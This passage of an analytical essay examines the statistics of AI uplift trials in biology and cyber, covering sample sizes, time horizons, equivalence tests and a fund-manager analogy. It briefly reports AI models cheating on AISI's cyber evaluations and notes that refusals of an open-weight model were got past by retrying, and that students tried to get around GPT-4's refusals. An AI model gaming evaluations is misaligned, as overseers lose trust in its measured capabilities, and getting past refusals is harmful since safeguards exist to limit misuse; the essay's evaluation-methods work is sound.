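The trial gives little direct support for the idea that more training would have produced much more uplift. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), and uploading more pictures made no visible difference. These comparisons are inconclusive because people may turn to a chatbot more often when their work is going badly, which would hide a real benefit. Randomly assigning some participants to longer training would be a better test.

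Better models would give the same participants fewer wrong answers, so the cloning result is probably the first that would change if the trial were repeated today. Newer models would make less difference if the main obstacle had been manual skill.

### The British findings and the missing repeat

AISI has also studied novices in the laboratory, and its summary sounds more alarming than the Active Site result. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rates and doesn't describe a control arm, though it says it hopes to release more results.

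Without a control arm, the first statement is compatible with any amount of uplift, including none. It is also true of the Active Site trial, where more than half of each group succeeded at cell culture. The finding about interaction seems to conflict with that of Hong and colleagues, who saw no clear link between heavier use and success, but their interval is wide enough to include a substantial link. AISI's observation also doesn't show that the extra interaction caused the success, since people who persist with an experiment have more chances to ask for help.

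AISI does give a comparison for written work. Non-experts who used AI to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's summary doesn't give the underlying success rates. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean 34% succeeded with AI, a risk ratio of 3.4. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean 82% with AI, a risk ratio of only 1.6. Either would be a large improvement, in line with Zhang's results on computer-based tasks and well above the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for work at the bench.

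The published results are consistent with one another. AI from 2024 and 2025 helped novices a great deal with written biology tasks and probably a little in the laboratory. The evidence for the laboratory effect comes almost entirely from the Active Site trial, because the Los Alamos pilot was too small to add much and AISI has published no figures for its own laboratory studies.

No team appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site has said it intends to run more trials, and Righetti has proposed running in-depth trials about twice a year. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work, and thought such studies could find more uplift.

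Righetti considers the success rate of novices without AI, 6.6%, one of the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed widely about it. A repeat of the trial could use that rate as a baseline, but it would still need its own internet-only group, because the rate is based on only five successes.

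## The cyber trials and their time limits

The closest cyber equivalent of the Active Site trial is a trial RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people, from novices to technical people with some security background, and gave a randomly chosen half of them AI chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, simulated attacks that take a series of steps to reach a final goal.

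On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated uplift in completion rates was generally not statistically significant.

Chance could easily produce an 18-point gain in a trial of this size. Suppose novices made up half the sample, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and their completion rate was 20% without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points. The evidence that AI helps novices more than technical people is even weaker. If the technical participants' rate was 40% without AI and 45% with it, the 13-point gap between the two gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

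Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparisons also include only people who finished, so the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much chatbots help when their safeguards are on, whereas the Active Site models ran without safety classifiers. An attacker could avoid many refusals by using a downloadable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused cyber tasks only occasionally, and that retrying a few times got past the refusals.

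AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Extra motivation matters little for a determined attacker, but some hackers are opportunists who try something for an evening. A chatbot that keeps them from giving up could increase the number of attacks.

A smaller study found a clearer effect by counting steps instead of completed attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, recorded 101 task attempts by 38 novices. People with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). However, an easy step counts as much as the one where most attacks get stuck. A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random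 person with the code would outdo one without it, but the interval (46% to 72%) includes 50%, which would mean no effect.

### Tasks that nobody finishes

If 78 people with AI and 78 without it attempt a chain and nobody finishes, the true success rate in either group could still be as high as about 4%. AI might have raised the rate fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, or had no effect. The result shows that chatbots didn't make the chain easy within eight hours, but it barely constrains the risk ratio.

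It also doesn't show how close people came to finishing, or how soon a better model might help them finish. A few months later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out the work themselves instead of only giving advice. The agents solved every RAND challenge in under an hour.

Whether a task is too hard depends on the time limit. Suppose AI makes everyone twice as fast, the limit is eight hours, and about two-thirds of people take between a third and three times the typical time (the median). The measured uplift then depends on the task:

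| Typical time without AI | Finish without AI | Finish with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 91% | 98% | 7 points |
| 8 hours | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 32 hours | 9% | 25% | 16 points |
| 128 hours | 0.4% | 2.3% | 2 points |

AI helps equally in every row, but a trial with 40 people per group would probably detect the benefit only on the 8-hour task. On the 128-hour task, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody in either group would finish. Raising the time limit to 32 hours would give the 32-hour task the success rates that the 8-hour task has now.

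Researchers should therefore choose the task and the time limit together, using a pilot. They can give people similar to the intended participants more time than the main trial will allow, and record when each person finishes each step. A sensible limit is the time by which perhaps a fifth to a half of the people without AI have finished, since that gives enough successes to count and leaves room for AI to increase the number. Some pilot participants should also have AI, to check whether it makes the task trivial. Ten people are too few for this pilot, because even if 20% of people can finish a chain, there is about a one-in-nine chance that all ten will fail.

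Sometimes the task has to be hard because the real attack is hard. In cyber trials, researchers can save a copy of the network at each stage and start some participants from a later one. This would show whether AI helps with the later steps even if few people reach them unaided, and it would fit RAND's recommendation to concentrate on the bottlenecks. But participants who start at a later stage don't know the network as well as those who got there themselves.

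### The NeuroGrid competition

Far more people took part in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. The company's report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. All of these teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

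The report's headline is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as human teams, but the average solve rates it gives are 27% and 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. The 3.2 is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, so hard challenges have a lot of influence on it. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams manage 40% and 1%. The two ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 1.3 times as high.

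Even the lower ratio doesn't measure uplift, because teams chose whether to use AI. Suppose AI makes no difference, and that 90% of strong teams solve at least one challenge, compared with 35% of the rest. If a fifth of the human-only teams are strong, 46% of all human-only teams will solve at least one. If 70% of the AI teams are strong, 73% of all AI teams will. Self-selection on that scale would explain the whole gap.

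Nobody knows how strong the teams would have been without AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* takes this as a sign that the people who least needed agents were the ones who used them, which would make AI look more useful than it is. But agents might also have lifted ordinary teams into the top 25, and the count fits either explanation.

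Hack The Box also reports that the ratio falls from 3.2 among all teams to 1.69 among the top 5%, and concludes that AI helps weaker teams more. The top teams are the ones that solved the most challenges, so this comparison selects teams by the result it is meant to explain. The ratio also has less room to be high among the top teams, because the human teams there already solve more of the challenges. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But there were eight times as many human teams, so the best human team would probably have solved more than the best AI team even if AI made no difference.

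The speed results are unclear too. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster, based on median times among the teams that solved each challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if a few AI teams took a very long time.

The organisers of such a competition could estimate AI's causal effect with little extra effort by taking teams willing to work with or without AI and randomly assigning them to one or the other. They could also let each team use AI on a random half of the challenges, although teams might then try less hard on the other half.

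### How researchers calculate an AI time horizon

AISI also tests AI alone on short cyber tasks and estimates its time horizon, which requires knowing how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. METR typically had about four people attempt each of its software tasks. It then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it had no valid timing, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth fails, the task counts as a two-hour task. Leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

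Researchers then run the AI on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The usual curve is logistic:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the expert's time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. A higher α means a more capable AI, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, or 2^(α/β).

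The formula is simplest when β is about 0.69, because doubling the length of a task then halves the AI's odds of success. An AI with a 50% horizon of four hours has even odds on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 odds on a two-hour task, and 4 to 1 odds on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance of success, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Readers told only that the AI has "a four-hour horizon" could mistake this for its 80% horizon and overestimate fourfold the length of task it can complete reliably.

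The curve can also be the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming a straight line and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Doubling times and token limits

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*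 found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend across some fifteen cyber benchmarks, so the jump doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks.

All these figures depend on how much computing the AI may use. AISI's 4.7-month estimate comes from tests that allowed 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

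A token limit affects an AI much as an eight-hour limit affects a novice. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### When models finish the longest tasks

The longest task in the suite behind the 4.7-month estimate takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the lower token limit. When a model almost never fails, researchers can't tell where its success rate would drop to 80%, so 12 hours is closer to a lower bound than an estimate. AISI partly addresses this by adding a penalty to the curve-fitting, which keeps the estimate finite. The 14-hour figure exceeds the length of the longest task, so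 it probably depends partly on the penalty and the assumed shape of the curve.

METR has the same difficulty with software. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Errors in the human completion times also matter most for the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for these errors might cut those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

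Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes a lot of expert time. Timing five experts on one 40-hour task takes 200 hours, and some of them may fail the task. The alternative is to keep the token limit low, which makes old and new models comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

AISI's larger simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are harder, but it has too few of them to fit a curve. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (interval 26% to 88%) and GPT-5.5 in three of ten (7% to 65%), so the intervals are wide. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Some successes in cyber tests may not be genuine, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

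### Expert hours are not uplift

Expert time measures how hard a task is, so it serves as a baseline for the AI. It doesn't measure how much the AI helps someone, because that depends on what the person could have done without it. Suppose an AI completes half of the tasks that take experts four hours, and anyone can start it with a simple request. A novice who would succeed 2% of the time alone gains 48 percentage points. An expert who would succeed 95% of the time alone gains little except speed.

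A longer horizon also increases uplift by different amounts on different tasks, so when AI capabilities double by this measure, attackers' success rates don't necessarily double. With the curve described above, doubling the AI's 50% horizon from four hours to eight raises its success rate from 80% to 89% on one-hour tasks, from 20% to 33% on 16-hour tasks, and from 6% to 11% on 64-hour tasks.

To estimate uplift from a time horizon, researchers need to know how often people succeed without AI. RAND's harder chains are useful for this because almost nobody without AI finished them in eight hours. If a novice could run an agent on these chains, nearly all of the agent's successes would count as uplift for that novice.

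### How cyber differs from biology

This shortcut works in cyber because an agent can do the whole task in software. Laboratory tasks also involve physical work, and an agent's skill with software may not carry over to it. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

Feedback is also much faster in cyber. An agent can often tell within seconds whether an attack has worked, and try again, whereas participants at the Active Site laboratory made a median of three or four attempts at cell culture in eight weeks. A few hours of testing can therefore cover many more attempts in cyber than in biology. A larger token budget is also more likely to help in cyber. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and found that every model stopped improving within its usual token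 limit on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

But cheap retries make test networks easier than real ones. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose each attempt to break in succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 20% with it, and each failure in a defended network has a 20% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. An AI that works fast and carelessly might raise that chance to 50%:

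| | No defenders, 50 attempts | With defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.5% | 36% |
| With AI | Almost 100% | 56% |
| With AI that sets off more alerts | Almost 100% | 33% |

The undefended test overstates everyone's chances of success, which is the familiar objection to it. It also makes AI's uplift hard to see, because almost everyone gets in eventually, and it can't distinguish an AI that helps attackers from one that gets them caught. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders, though the results would then depend on the defenders' skill. The defenders would presumably need AI too, since real defenders have it.

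## How many participants a trial needs

The Active Site trial was the largest of its kind, yet it couldn't show whether AI had cut novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had used a standard method to calculate how many people they needed, but far fewer succeeded than they had expected.

To compare two success rates, each arm of a trial needs about

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

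people, where:

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates that researchers expect without AI and with it. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.
- The square bracket measures luck, meaning how much the two arms' results would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people.
- *z*α depends on the significance level, the risk of a false alarm when AI has no effect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level it is 1.645. A two-sided test, which also looks for harm, uses 1.96 and needs 23% more people.
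- *z*β depends on the statistical power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For 90% power it is 1.282.

Hong and colleagues chose a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, so the first term is 2.927², or about 8.56. They expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which gives 8.56 × 0.393 / 0.0467 = 72 people per arm. They settled on 75 per arm and enrolled 153 people in all.

Other assumptions would have led to a much larger trial. The table includes predictions from a survey of forecasters, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, and two comparisons from the invented example:

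| Success without AI and with it | Basis | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | The researchers' plan | 72 |
| 12% and 27% | Median forecaster | 115 |
| 8% and 16% | Median "superforecaster" | 280 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | The internet group's actual rate, doubled | 350 |
| 10% and 30% | Invented example, new model against the internet | 65 |
| 25% and 30% | Invented example, new model against last year's | 1,360 |

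The plan relied on simulations from a pilot, which put success without AI at 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production. The actual rates were 18% and 12%. Hong and colleagues later recalculated the trial's power using the actual success rate of the internet group, the control arm, on the whole sequence. They found that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to 17.5%). This calculation takes only the control arm's rate from the data, so it is more useful than the kind of after-the-fact power calculation that is often criticized, which uses the effect the trial happened to find and so only restates its p-value.

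When success is rare, the number of successes matters more than the number of people. Detecting a doubling with 90% power takes a little over 20 successes in the control arm if the base rate is around 10%, and about 25 if the rate is much lower. The internet group had five successes. At a base rate of 1%, researchers would need about 2,500 people per arm.

Few uplift studies come close to that. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the 16 studies they discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each arm and a base rate of 10%, a study has 90% power only if AI more than triples the success rate.

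The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's article for METR. A trial with 350 people per arm would cost about $8.7 million at the same cost per person, but probably less in practice because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

### What forecasters expected

Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The virologists' median predictions were the furthest off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters came closest, though chance could explain the differences between such small groups. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate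 effects in social science experiments, so researchers who rely on experts' expectations will often recruit too few people.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems reasonable, because the trial could rule out little and novices with chatbots are only one possible cause of an outbreak.

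The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the 2030 figure is right and the internet-only rate stays at 6.6%, a repeat of the same size would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Reaching 90% power would take about 700 people per arm. But AI has often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, and the same could happen in the laboratory. A trial with 88 people per arm would have 90% power to detect an uplift of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a result that would matter for policy.

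### What a non-significant result rules out

Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to do nothing or to double the odds of success. The test would find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time if AI did nothing, and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds. Learning only that the result was "not significant" should therefore lower this person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. In a trial with 90% power, the same result would lower it to about 10%.

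To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test, which reverses the usual assumption of no effect. They choose in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, called the margin. They then assume that the true uplift is at least that large, and reject this assumption only if the data would be very surprising under it. The standard version tests separately for a large benefit and a large harm, which amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two margins. For misuse, only the upper margin matters, because a model that hinders attackers is not a concern.

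Suppose AI truly makes no difference, the base rate *p* is 6.6%, and the margin is a doubling. Working with the logarithm of the risk ratio, the number of people per arm is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [2(1 − *p*)/*p*] / (ln 2)²,

where 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. This gives 6.18 × 28.3 / 0.48, or roughly 360 people per arm, nearly five times as many as Active Site had. With a fixed margin of 6.6 percentage points, about 175 would do, because the limit would no longer move with the control arm's luck. Ruling out a doubling is much harder if AI does help a little. If it multiplies success by 1.42, the trial's estimate for a typical task, researchers would need about 1,250 people per arm.

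The Active Site trial came close to ruling out a doubling of the success rate, partly because the AI group happened to do slightly worse than the internet group. With four successes against five, the p-value for the hypothesis that AI doubles the rate is about 0.07. A fivefold increase lies well outside the trial's confidence interval.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the margin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and recommends 95% power to detect it. With a base rate of 6.6%, that takes only about 44 people per arm. But a model could then raise novices' success rate to 30% and still fall below the level of concern. When Parry and colleagues' forecasters imagined a repeat with a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose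 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

If nobody succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true success rate. When that rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. If all 77 people with AI had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.9%, or 39 successes among 1,000 attackers. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants, all of whom failed, to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

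Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating the uplift ratio as infinite when people can do a task with AI but not without it, and giving such cases the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, a control arm with no successes is poor evidence that people can't do the task without AI. Suppose 2% of people succeed with or without AI, and each arm has 50 people. There is a 23% chance that nobody in the control arm succeeds and somebody in the AI arm does, so the measured ratio would be infinite even though the AI made no difference.

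Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, a risk ratio of 2.6. If AI had truly doubled a 6.6% success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have succeeded on average, so the trial could have found a significant effect only by overstating it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that repeats of social and behavioural studies typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

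### Fifty comparisons in one study

Measuring many outcomes creates another problem. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The study gave 50 biologists and 50 students up to five hours each for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Experts scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found each task.

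OpenAI's GPT-4 study had five tasks, five measures and two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a p-value would have to be below 0.001. None of the differences was significant after OpenAI's correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

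The correction makes real effects much harder to detect. A test with 90% power at the 5% level has only about 43% power at the 0.1% level. With 25 people in each arm, OpenAI would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations without the correction. With a correction for 50 tests, the difference would have to be 1.1 standard deviations to give the same chance.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI shouldn't have used the correction for 50 tests, because the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only test. Marcus was right that such a correction is a poor way to answer one main question. But OpenAI's report doesn't name total accuracy as a main outcome chosen in advance, and corrections exist to prevent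 researchers from picking an outcome afterwards because it gives a significant result. Researchers can avoid this dispute by naming one main outcome before the trial and labelling the others exploratory.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI also found that on each of the five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it scored at least eight out of ten. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a one-in-32 chance. But the same people did every task, so a GPT-4 group that happened to include abler biologists would tend to lead on all five. On one task, four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored that high, compared with one of 25 without it. Marcus called that a fourfold increase, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in six.

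Still, "at most a mild uplift" is too strong a claim. If the biologists' average gain of 0.88 points out of ten only just reached significance without the correction, its 95% confidence interval would extend to about 1.9 points. OpenAI said its study could detect only very large effects, and that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous. The scoring may also have hidden some knowledge because, as Walsh pointed out, people who missed an early step got no credit for later steps they got right.

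It is also unclear why the biologists gained more than the students, because the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The result is also a poor guide to later models. In Zhang's study, leading models from mid-2025 made novices more than three times as accurate on written biology tasks.

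A larger study would have given a clearer answer, but it would also have taught more people something about creating biological threats. OpenAI kept the number of participants low for that reason.

### Learning more from the same number of people

Hong and colleagues got more out of their data by combining the five tasks in a hierarchical model. In simplified form, such a model estimates AI's effect on one task as a weighted average of that task's own result and the average across all tasks. The weight on the task's own result is

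τ² / (τ² + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard error of that result and τ is how much AI's true effect varies from task to task, both on the logarithmic scale.

For cloning, the observed risk ratio was 0.85 and *s* was about 0.355. Suppose the average ratio across tasks is 1.3. If AI's effects are similar across tasks (τ = 0.2), the cloning result gets 24% of the weight and the estimate for cloning rises to 1.17. If the effects vary more (τ = 0.5), the cloning result gets 66% of the weight and the estimate is 0.98. Whether AI appears to help with cloning therefore depends on τ, and five tasks provide little evidence about τ. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate the effect on a typical task, but it can't replace a larger trial of the whole sequence. Five tasks done by one person are also less informative than one task done by each of five people, because able people tend to do well on all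 five.

Scoring partial progress can help more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that individual tasks and steps were more informative than the full sequence because more people completed them. If people's progress follows a bell curve and AI moves everyone forward by the same small amount, a test that uses the full scores needs about a quarter as many people as one that counts only the 6.6% who finish.

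However, AI may not help equally at every step. The ordinal model that Hong and colleagues used for partial progress assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same factor. In cloning, the AI group led at every step except the last, so the assumption looks doubtful for the last step, which matters most. A graded outcome is good evidence that AI helps people make progress, but researchers still need to report how many participants finish.

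Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots, which would help researchers choose a trial's size, though they wouldn't directly increase its power. Suppose 40 people attempt the whole sequence without AI. At least five would succeed in about nine pilots out of ten if the true success rate were the planned 18.8%, but in only one out of eight if it were 6.6%. Such a pilot would probably have shown that the planned rate was too high, but it would have needed half as many people as one arm of the trial, for the full eight weeks. A less demanding option is to run the trial in batches and recalculate the sample size after the first one, using the combined success rate of both arms so that nobody learns which arm is ahead.

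One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilots. This could reveal unclear instructions or a loophole in the scoring, but it is unlikely to give a realistic base rate. Simulated responses can also increase a study's calculated power. In an example from *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), a study of 100 people has about 52% power to detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. By the same formula, 400 responses would give 98%. But if the language model is wrong about how novices behave, generating more responses will only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

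### Should uplift studies test for significance at all?

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. It argues that false positives in a young field set bad precedents, especially when researchers have many ways to analyse their data. It allows a looser level for direct repeats and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. When there is no good estimate of the likely effect, it advises planning for 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A two-sided test at the 0.005 level with 90% power needs about 370 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, and about 210 to detect 0.4.

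The stricter significance level would make dangerous effects easier to miss. It would have cut the power of Hong and colleagues' trial from about 91% to 58%, even if their planned success rates had been right. OpenAI argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same argument and therefore recommend the ordinary 5% level, 95% power and lenient corrections for multiple tests, with the uncorrected p-values also reported.

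A demanding standard makes sense whichever claim researchers make. A significance level of 0.005 is defensible for the claim that AI helps novices. To claim that a model is safe because it gives no important uplift, researchers need an equivalence test, because failing to reach 0.005 in an ordinary test doesn't show that any uplift is too small to matter.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, would give up on significance testing. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would instead record in detail which mistakes people make and how AI changes the way they work. Variation between people is a weak reason to abandon testing, since random assignment and the sample-size formula already account for it. A stronger reason is that a study of ten people is too small to detect any realistic effect, though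 observing them closely can still show how AI misleads them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a simple yes-or-no decision. But developers do have to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and a description of people's mistakes can't show how much AI changed their chances of success.

Their rule of thumb for sample size is to divide one by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people with AI, which they consider a reasonable number for detecting a 1% success rate. But at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would succeed. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 300 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success.

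The two sides agree on more than the 0.005 level suggests. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends using interviews and chat logs, and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead of sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant". For the Los Alamos pilot, researchers would report the trouble people had with ChatGPT's instructions, along with a risk ratio of 1.33 for finishing within two attempts and its confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.

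## How long a record must be: methods from judging investment managers

Investors face an older version of this problem when they try to tell a skilled fund manager from a lucky one. If a thousand managers picked shares at random, and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row. The methods for deciding when a manager's record is long enough also help with uplift trials. The parallels below are my own reasoning unless I name a source for them.

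A manager's excess return is the fund's return minus the return on a benchmark, an alternative the investor could have held, such as a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* defines the information ratio (IR) as the average excess return divided by active risk, which is the standard deviation of the excess return. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an IR of 0.5. The better-known Sharpe ratio is calculated the same way, with a safe investment such as cash as the benchmark, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

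Suppose each year's result is independent of the others. Let *m* be the average yearly excess return over *T* years and *s* its standard deviation. The average then has a standard error of *s*/√*T*. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the record is from what a manager without skill would be expected to produce:

*t* = *m* / (*s*/√*T*) = (*m*/*s*) × √*T* = IR × √*T*.

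*The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) derives the same relationship for that ratio. One-sided 95% confidence requires a *t* of about 1.645, so a manager with a measured IR of 0.5 needs a record of (1.645/0.5)² = 10.8 years. Over that period, a manager whose true IR is 0.5 has only an even chance of a record that good, because bad luck can lower the measured IR. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes ((1.645 + 0.842)/0.5)², or about 25 years.

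| True information ratio | Years until the expected record reaches 95% confidence | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five common mistakes, including neglecting statistical power and treating a p-value as the probability that a manager has no skill. Suppose one manager in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. After 10.8 years, half of the skilled managers and 5% of the others pass a test at the 5% significance level, so only 53% of those who pass are skilled.

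### The wrong benchmark

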